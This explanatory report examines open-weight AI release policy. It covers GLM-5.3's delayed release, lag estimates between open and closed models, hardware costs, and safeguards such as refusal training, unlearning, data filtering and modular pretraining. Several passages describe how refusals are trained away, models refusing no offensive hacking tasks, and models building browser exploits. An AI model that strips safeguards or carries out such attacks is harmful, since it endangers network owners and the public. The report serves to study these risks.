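The first row made headlines because GLM-5.3 came first, but all eight models in Z.AI's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, so the test hardly separates them. In the other two rows, GLM-5.3 did much better than GLM-5.2, but a large gap remains. noze's *GLM-5.3* also points out that Z.AI adjusted the six-hour budget for how fast each model produces text, so it is not six hours of actual time. Z.AI did not run the American models on this test itself.

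Z.AI said it would spend the two weeks completing its security assessments and strengthening safeguards. These included screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. The company also planned to audit open-source projects for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Z.AI published that figure on the day of the announcement, so it describes work done before the delay.

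According to noze, the weights appeared three days early, on 25 August, but Z.AI's own post is dated 28 August. The delay therefore lasted 11 to 14 days. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model about 94,000 times.

There is little evidence that the delay made the released model safer. The model card gives no results from the safety evaluation. Screening and monitoring protect Z.AI's own service, but the company acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests, and that Anthropic got past its safeguards with relatively simple techniques. The partners may have used their early access to fix software, but Z.AI has published no account of what they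 did in those two weeks.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at Anthropic and OpenAI, which require organisations to register before they can use the most cyber-capable models. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI. The warning came before Z.AI released the weights, but it did not change the release schedule.

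A longer delay might have achieved more. Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, far below GLM-5.3. In July the British and American testing bodies had found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the test's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. GLM-5.3 was still the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index on 16 October, seven weeks after its release. If Z.AI had kept the weights, people who wanted an open model that strong would probably have had to wait at least those seven weeks longer, because nobody else offered the equivalent model that the futility argument relies on.

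### Measuring how far open-weight models trail

Single cases may be unusual, so several groups have measured the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Their estimates differ, partly because they measure different things.

Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by counting back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

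The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. A model that won in only 6% of them would still count, though it is probably weaker than the closed one. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

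Under the stricter rule, for example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind closed models when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 scored by Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

In October 2025 Epoch had found an average lag of three months. That average covers almost three years, from January 2023, while the later figure of four months covers a five-month period, so the two figures don't by themselves show that the lag grew. Both could be right even if the lag had risen and fallen several times in between.

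AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and some for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

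AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out.

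From both kinds of test together, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they include no human defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

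In May, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a range of abilities. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

| Who measured, and when | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best at each date since January 2023 | General | 3 months on average |
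| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best on each day of January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average; 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
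| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows concern the same model and the same kind of ability. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, around the beginning of February. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February. A lag of four months would place it in the second half of April, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two estimates are two or three months apart, so they differ on whether GLM-5.3 had matched the April jump in hacking ability. Anthropic's results suggest that it nearly had, at least in building attacks from known flaws.

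The choice of benchmark makes an even larger difference. One way to measure the lag is to count the time from when a closed model first reaches a certain score to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, this method gives a recent lag of roughly 4 to 6 months when the questions are public and 8 to 10 months when they are private. For both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

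Epoch thinks open-weight models probably lag further behind on private benchmarks because their developers tune them harder to do well on public ones. If so, the private results are a better guide to what the models can do on unfamiliar work, and withholding delays others by longer than the usual figures suggest. But hosting problems may account for part of the difference. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model look worse than it is.

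The lag also varies with the task. On Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. For a developer deciding whether to withhold a model because of one dangerous ability, the lag for that ability is more useful than an average across all tasks.

### What the lag leaves out

All of these comparisons use closed models that outsiders could test. Epoch includes only models with enough public results to receive a score, and notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable ones. Unreleased versions of Claude and GPT, for example, proved theorems this autumn. The true lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore longer than the measured one. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it four months after release, the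 measured lag would be four months but the true lag would be seven.

The figures also cover only past delays, because researchers can't measure how long open-weight models take to reach a level until they have reached it. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 came close to repeating Mythos Preview's jump, but the next jump may take more or less time to match.

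A four-month lag measures the delay that the leading closed developers achieve together when none of them releases its weights, not the delay that each company's decision causes. Suppose three companies have equivalent closed models and nobody else can build one for another four months. The public waits four months if all three withhold their weights, but if one publishes sooner, the wait ends and the other two companies' restraint achieves nothing further. One company's refusal accounts for the whole delay only if the others would have refused too. That was roughly the situation after Mythos Preview, since OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-5.5.

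### How others catch up

Withholding slows some ways of catching up much more than others, and it slows independent work least. Z.AI improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in about two months by training it on a larger and more varied set of tasks. The company used AI agents to build many of the practice environments because its own developers could not make enough. None of this requires a rival's weights. Keeping a model secret can't stop others from improving their own models this way, and announcing a strong result shows them that it is possible.

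Published methods spread more widely, and the developer has some control over that. GPT-2's imitators worked from OpenAI's paper. A developer who wants to slow imitators has to withhold the method as well as the weights, and even that does little once the important ideas are common knowledge. Published weights also speed up imitation. Z.AI started GLM-5.3 from its own earlier base model, but the weights of GLM-5.2 were public, so another company with enough hardware and skill could have started from them.

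Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, but it can be very cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to teach the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make. It answered ordinary requests in the OpenAI model's style but lacked some of its knowledge.

When a company withholds its weights but sells access, others can still train their own models on its model's answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. If the suspicion is right, Z.AI collected GPT-5.5's answers and trained on them within about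 eight weeks, since GPT-5.5 came out in late April and GLM-5.2 in mid-June. That would help explain why the lag is so short, but two models can perform alike without one being copied from the other.

Restricting the service slows distillation. Only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos Preview, so outsiders had no easy way to collect its answers. Fable 5 passes some requests that look like distillation to Opus 4.8, along with many requests about hacking, so an imitator who asks how to build an attack gets mostly the older model's answers. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview anyway, which suggests that Z.AI used other means, probably its own training and perhaps the answers of other companies' models. If so, tighter control over distillation would lengthen the delay somewhat but not make it permanent.

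Theft could end the delay at once, because anyone who copies a closed model's weights and has the hardware can run it the same day. The developer's own security is the only protection against this, though withholding does limit the number of places the weights could leak from. Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights after sharing them with outside researchers. The lack of confirmed thefts so far is encouraging, but a state that had stolen a leading model would have good reason to keep it secret.

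Withholding weights works best against people who cannot train a strong model and must wait for someone to publish one, including most criminals and nearly all individuals. It works much less well against a well-funded laboratory that is already only a few months behind. Concern about many careless or malicious users is therefore a better reason to withhold than concern about one determined rival, at least until that rival publishes its own model.

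### Delaying the training itself

A company can also hold back earlier, by postponing the training of a dangerous system. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would not begin the main training run of its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. It would spend the time on security and alignment (making the model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

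In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how quickly AI might develop, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. That is roughly one day for every two to three weeks that Anthropic waits. The figure is a model forecast rather than a measurement, but a small number is plausible. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it may recover part of the lost time once the training starts, and its competitors have not agreed to wait.

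The estimate is consistent with the twenty-week gap between Mythos Preview and a comparable open-weight model. Withholding the weights kept a finished system from people who could not have built it, while delaying training mainly slows Anthropic itself and has very little effect on the rivals closest behind. The six weeks may still be worthwhile if they make Anthropic's next model safer, but that benefit depends on the work its staff do in that time and hardly at all on slowing anyone else.

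## Who can run a released system

Published systems differ greatly in how many people have the hardware and skill to run them, but both main arguments about withholding assume that "anyone" can.

### The hardware for Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest models anyone can download, has about 2.78 trillion weights. The memory they take up depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each one. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model would need 5.56 terabytes. Moonshot stored most of the model at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, which would take 1.39 terabytes if it applied to every weight. According to AMD (2026), which makes chips that can run the model, the published files come to about 1.56 terabytes. They are larger because some parts remain at 16 bits and the compressed parts need extra numbers to decode them.

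Kimi K3 uses only about 103 billion of these weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly every layer has 896 groups of weights, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each token. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them loaded.

A model this large normally runs on data-centre GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. Together they need room for at least 1,560 gigabytes:

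| Nvidia chips | Total memory | Rent per hour | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 | 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB (too little) | – | – |
| 8 B200 | 8 × 180 = 1,440 GB (too little) | – | – |
| 16 H200 | 16 × 141 = 2,256 GB | $64 to $174 | About $416,000 for the chips alone |
| 8 B300 | 8 × 288 = 2,304 GB | $57 to $142 | $550,000 to $650,000 for a complete server |

The rents and the B300 purchase price come from Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 Pricing* (2026), a cloud company's survey of public price lists and resellers' quotes. The H200 purchase price is 16 times Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of $26,000 per chip.

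The cheapest listed rate for a B300 is $7.10 an hour, so eight cost about $1,360 a day. At Amazon's rate, eight cost about $3,420 a day. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a whole server for rent from $40,228 a month, so buying one for $600,000 would take about 15 months to become cheaper than renting, even with free electricity. The eight chips can draw 11.2 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so they can't run in most homes and offices.

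Few individuals could buy such a server, but many could rent one for a day. Judging by cost alone, at least thousands of companies and universities could probably afford to keep one running for months, though nobody seems to have counted them. The 94,000 early downloads of GLM-5.3 are a poor guide to how many people or organizations can run that model, because one team may download it several times and some people who download it cannot run it. Others use a hosting company's copy without downloading anything. Renters may also have trouble finding an available server, since large customers have reserved much of the B300 supply under long contracts.

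Someone who rents one server also has far less capacity than the developer. A user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200 chips reported on Hugging Face that it produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, and about 147 a second in total when handling 54 requests at once. Newer chips are faster, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more for serving customers, according to the cloud company Northflank. A single slow copy may be enough to break into a computer network, but it might not be enough to turn a proto-AGI into an AGI if that took thousands of copies or a long period of learning.

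### What a home computer can run

Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming GPU costing under $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights would fill about 49 such cards. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the real lag behind the best models may be somewhat longer.

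Epoch's comparison stops in August 2025. Z.AI has since published GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* cites a test in which Flash produced about 20 tokens a second on a GPU costing roughly $6,000. The post also says Flash should run on a Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory, priced from about $9,500. Both are consumer products, though they cost more than the machine in Epoch's study. Nobody has measured how far Flash trails the best closed models the way Epoch did for earlier small models, so it is unclear whether the delay is still under a year.

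Meanwhile, the largest open-weight models have become harder to run. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, needs about 670 gigabytes for its weights. Kimi K3 needs 2.3 times as much, although Moonshot stores most of its weights at half the precision. So only people with access to a server can run a very large model when it is first published. Many more people get similar abilities later, when somebody publishes a small model that performs about as well.

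### Running a system and improving it

Scott Alexander worries less about open-source AI than he did in 2015 because people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. Training the next model takes enormous computing power, which a downloaded copy does not supply. In his 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that OpenAI's early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet".

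The difference in cost is very large. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion weights, a quarter as many as Kimi K3. Its developers planned the main training run for 512 B200 chips over about 70 days, or roughly 860,000 chip-hours. B200s rent for about a dollar an hour less than B300s, so the run would cost about $5 million to $14 million at list prices, excluding staff, failed experiments and later training. A holder with eight B200s would need more than 12 years to do the same computing.

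The leading developers spend far more than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost $7 billion, and that the cost of the leading machine was growing 1.9-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, partly to serve its customers, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An average hour of that spending, about $4.5 million, would rent an eight-chip B300 server for nine years.

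Alexander also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models were safe and the open ones dangerous, the companies behind the closed models would have that time to warn people and prepare. This is reassuring only if companies can control their own models, and Alexander thinks nobody yet knows how to do that.

A holder can also improve a model by training it further, as Z.AI did to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. This takes more hardware than running the model. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight and the numbers used to adjust it. For Kimi K3, that is 44.5 terabytes, or about 155 B300 chips, which together rent for at least $1,100 an hour. Methods that train only a small set of added weights are much cheaper, and they are enough for most people who remove a model's safeguards. Alexander's claim that holders cannot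 improve a model is therefore true of most people who can run one, but not of a well-funded company.

### Whether AI-assisted research closes the gap

The gap between people's ability to run a model and their ability to improve it would matter less if AI could do the research for them. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.AI advertised GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI can further train another model. A person who downloads GLM-5.2 therefore also gets some help with improving models.

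Current models do not replace a research team. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Even a model that was very good at research would need computing power for its experiments. The leading companies can run many more copies of better models and give them far more computing power, so AI assistance could widen their lead over an ordinary holder of a released system.

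A holder of a released system can do harm without overtaking the leading companies. If there is some level of ability at which a careless launch becomes irreversible, the holder only has to reach that level, and other people's research makes doing so cheaper every year. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability may fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1.7 million in a year and about $28,000 in two. If the cost fell only threefold a year, it would take more than seven years to reach $28,000.

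The faster figure is uncertain, though the direction of the trend is less so. One commenter on the post argues that training costs have become a worse measure of total cost, because many recent models also use a lot of computing power to reason through each task. Alexander's revised view describes well what holders of a released system can do in 2026, but AI-assisted research could make it out of date, and at the faster rate this might take only a few years.

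### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog is closer to what Alexander feared in 2015, because its developers published the algorithms themselves. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt described it as a framework they were still developing, along with applications to games, robotics and conversation. Goertzel and colleagues have since been rebuilding it as Hyperon, which is also open source. Anyone can download and run the program, but the code does not contain the knowledge that an AGI would have to learn, so running it does not produce a working mind.

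Nobody, including its developers, can currently launch an AGI from this code. If the design eventually works, the number of people who could do so will depend on how much teaching and computing power it needs. Only a few organisations could finish it if it needs as much as today's leading models, but many people could if a good programmer can teach it on a few rented machines, and each of them could also improve the design. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, since nobody has yet built an AGI this way.

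The developers could also publish a copy of a successful system's AtomSpace, which stores what it has learned. Recipients could then skip the teaching, much as people who download weights skip the training. A team that wanted to keep its code open but limit how many people have the taught system would do better to withhold the learned knowledge. That would not help for long if others could easily teach their own copies.

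### How much skill a holder needs

Setting up a large model can be difficult even for someone with the hardware. The Hugging Face user first tried a program that left almost no memory on each chip for running Kimi K3, and doubling the number of chips to 32 hardly helped. A second program worked after the user corrected its network settings and stopped 16 processes from interfering with one another's temporary files. Few people could have found these faults, but the user posted the solution and the scripts, so the next person needs much less skill.

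People used to need expertise of their own to use a model for difficult tasks, but AI now supplies much of it. Building an attack from a published security fix, for example, used to be slow work for specialists. Mythos Preview, a model whose access Anthropic still controlled, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the shortage of such expertise was largely no longer an obstacle. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes the company's conclusion that a "lone operator" could now do a month's worth of this work in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

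By October an open-weight model could do similar work. In the Firefox study, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six releases of the browser from fixes that had not yet reached users. Each cost about $1,000, which a criminal with modest savings could afford. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, adds that each took the model 12 to 48 hours.

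The study is weaker evidence that an unskilled person could do this. Epoch's researchers built the environment the model worked in and gave it the information it needed. All six attacks also relied partly on the same unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since fixed, so they are not six independent successes. When the researchers tried the same approach on Google's Chrome browser, they failed despite spending about $100,000.

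Anthropic's test of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash supports the same conclusion. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model built an attack from known flaws with eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.AI's prices, the work cost $20.40. The people supervising the model were security researchers, who could probably do more in 20 minutes than a beginner could. Still, one expert can now supervise many such attempts in a day.

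These results weaken the reassurance that Goertzel and Pitt drew from terrorists' lack of technical skill. A model that does the technical work removes part of that barrier, at least for tasks done entirely on a computer. It does not give anyone a motive, and building a weapon in a laboratory still takes practical skill.

Hackers have been quick to take an interest. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Agent software can work with open or closed models, so that attack does not show that open weights were necessary. Goertzel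 and Pitt's observation may still hold for the groups they had in mind, but hackers, unlike those groups, already have computer skills, so it offers little reassurance about skilled criminals and states.

### How the number of holders changes

A developer who wants to estimate the number of holders has to ask who could run the system and, separately, who could make it more dangerous:

| What the developer publishes | Who can run it in 2026 | Who can substantially improve it |
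|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | Many individuals, on a good home computer | Many skilled individuals, within the limits of a small model |
| A very large open-weight model | Organisations, and skilled individuals who rent a server | Well-funded companies and governments |
| AGI code without learned knowledge | Anyone can run the program, but nobody has a working AGI | Experts in the design |
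| A proto-AGI with its learned knowledge | Anyone with the hardware it needs, which could be a laptop or a data centre | Possibly most of the people who can run it, if progress depends mainly on the algorithm |

Thousands of people might be able to misuse a large open-weight model for hacking, while only a few organisations could develop it into a system that might escape human control. The simple launch calculations should therefore use a different number of holders for each danger.

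The number of people who can run an open-weight model usually grows after release. Other people publish instructions, hosting companies offer the model, and smaller models catch up with it. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power. The growth may not be smooth, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply and a shortage can raise the price of renting them. But a developer cannot withdraw the weights when hardware becomes cheaper, so counting only the people who can run the model on release day may greatly underestimate the risk.

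With a system like Hyperon, the number of people able to run an AGI could rise much more suddenly. The code might be public for years while nobody can make an AGI from it. If one team then taught the system successfully and published what the system had learned, everyone with suitable hardware would immediately be able to run the AGI.

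## Whether a system can be released without letting others run it unsafely

A developer has options between publishing a whole system and withholding all of it. It can try to remove a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, or try to make that ability hard for others to restore. It can also limit what it shares, when, and with whom.

These methods may protect against misuse, accidents or both. Misuse is using a system to do harm deliberately, such as breaking into a company's network. In an accident, the system does something its holder did not intend and cannot stop. A model that lacks information about viruses is less useful to a bioterrorist, but it could still escape a careless owner's control. Researchers designed most of these methods to prevent misuse, whereas the people who worried about OpenCog mainly feared an accident.

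### Training a model to resist changes

The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but some open-weight models barely have it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both helpful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Developers also publish separate models that screen requests and answers, but anyone who has the weights can run the main model without the screening models.

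Anyone who has a model's weights can easily train away its refusals, so researchers have looked for changes that last longer. Circuit breaking trains a model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity while harmless topics leave it unchanged. Unlearning adjusts a finished model until it does badly on a chosen subject.

Existing safeguards have not lasted long against people who can change a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undo them. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and anyone able to run a hundred can probably run several thousand. The safeguards probably fail because they mostly change how a model uses its knowledge and leave the knowledge itself in the weights.

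Someone with a copy of a model can also undo circuit breaking by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a protected model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, the protection quickly stopped working. A company adapting a model to its own documents could remove the protection without noticing.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have criticised such methods for weakening useful abilities or being too easy to get around, but think it is far too early to give up on them.

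### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can instead filter the text a model trains on, to try to stop the model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text.

Their filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched every document for terms that another AI model had collected from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. More than 90% of the searched documents had so few of these terms that they went straight into the training data. A small model trained to sort text then checked the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power that training required. In the strictest version, the team skipped this second check and dropped every document the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the main dataset.

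The researchers tested the filtered models with public questions on harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Many of these multiple-choice questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

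The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models with the earlier safeguards. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either.

This attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $140 to $370 at current rental prices, so the cost of computing power would not prevent a longer attack. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of getting good training material may be an obstacle, because the questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and actually dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Most individuals could not afford that, though a government could.

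Someone with a copy of the model can also give it the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood both further training and a supplied passage together. Someone who has already found the right passage needs the model less, though a model may still help a beginner understand it.

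The models in this study were small and not competitive with others of their size. The results therefore don't show whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from the rest of its knowledge.

### Why filtering works better for biology than for hacking

Filtering had a much smaller effect on the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each task in the company's test used a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

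The filter lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score only from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filter therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails to exploit one flaw can often try another.

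Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot started filtering later than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered from the beginning of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. The company filtered only the data for this later training, so whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking stayed in the weights.

Hacking skills are also harder to separate from the skills a developer wants to keep. Moonshot had not set out to train its model to hack. It traced the ability to security material in the model's general data and to security tasks among its many training tasks, and it removed both but kept ordinary coding. A model that can read a large program, find a mistake and test a correction already has most of the skills needed to attack that program. Making a particular virus more dangerous depends more on specialised facts,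 which appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for this kind of precise knowledge.

An attacker can usually also give the model the missing information, because much of it is in the target's own code. Hacking ability is also easier to train back into a model than biological ability. Old flaws and their fixes are public, and a computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked, so a holder can generate practice tasks automatically. Checking a method in biology may take weeks in a laboratory. Z.AI more than doubled its GLM model's score for building attacks in about two months with further training that included such tasks, although this training required far more resources than most holders have.

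Moonshot was only trying to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability, and says that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the filter put K3.1 Pro behind an open model it would otherwise have beaten. By that standard the filter made a difference, though the released model can still do a great deal of harm.

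### Keeping dangerous abilities in removable parts

Filtering also produces only one version of a model. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from everyone else, and training a second large model for the laboratory would be extremely expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. The work is a collaboration between AE Studio, Anthropic and an independent researcher. They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, its main part and its virology module both process the text, but training always adjusts the module and only sometimes adjusts the main part. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in the module. On ordinary text, training occasionally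 switches on a random module so that the main part learns to work with or without one. The developer can then delete any combination of modules, so a single run with four modules gives 16 possible versions.

They first tried this on children's stories sorted by topic. They scored each model by the percentage of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. When they kept the module for alien encounters and removed the one for deadlines, the model scored 99% on alien stories and only 61% on deadline stories. Filtering gave almost the same results, 99% and 65%. The scores on deadline stories are well above zero because a model learns a lot about any story from other stories.

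The team then tested models with 800 million weights on more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modules again worked about as well as filtering, and producing five versions of a model took a fifth as much training. When trained further on the removed subjects, the models regained less knowledge than a model protected by unlearning did. In tests of models with up to 5 billion weights, removal was more effective in larger models.

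Modules may also work better than filtering when a developer has failed to label some sensitive documents. When half the training text had no labels, the model with its modules removed performed on the sensitive subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through, because the unlabelled documents had stayed in its training data. Once a module specialises in a subject, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

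A developer could release an open-weight model without the sensitive modules and host the full version on its own servers for approved laboratories. Everyone else could still run, study and adapt the published part. Dario Amodei's reply to the open-weights letter, published by Anthropic, mentions this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

The evidence is still limited. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens when they tried to restore the removed subjects, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that a larger effort would partly succeed even against filtering. They measured how well the models predicted text. A model that predicts cybersecurity papers badly may still be able to break into a computer, so the result does not show that modules would have worked better than Moonshot's filter. The researchers also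 don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant, or whether it works in the largest models.

### Releasing less, later or to fewer people

A developer can also leave the system as it is and restrict the release. Each way of doing so preserves different benefits of openness:

| What the developer does | What outsiders can still do | What they lose |
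|---|---|---|
| Publishes only a smaller model | Run it privately, adapt it and study its weights | The larger model's abilities, and the chance to study them |
| Gives the full weights to selected researchers | Learn from independent research on the full model | The freedom to use or check it without the developer's approval |
| Publishes the full weights after a delay | Everything, once the delay is over | Early access |

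Smaller models are safer only if the dangerous ability needs a large one. Security researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, which is much smaller than GLM-5.3, to build an attack for about $20. A developer therefore has to test the small model rather than assume its size makes it safe.

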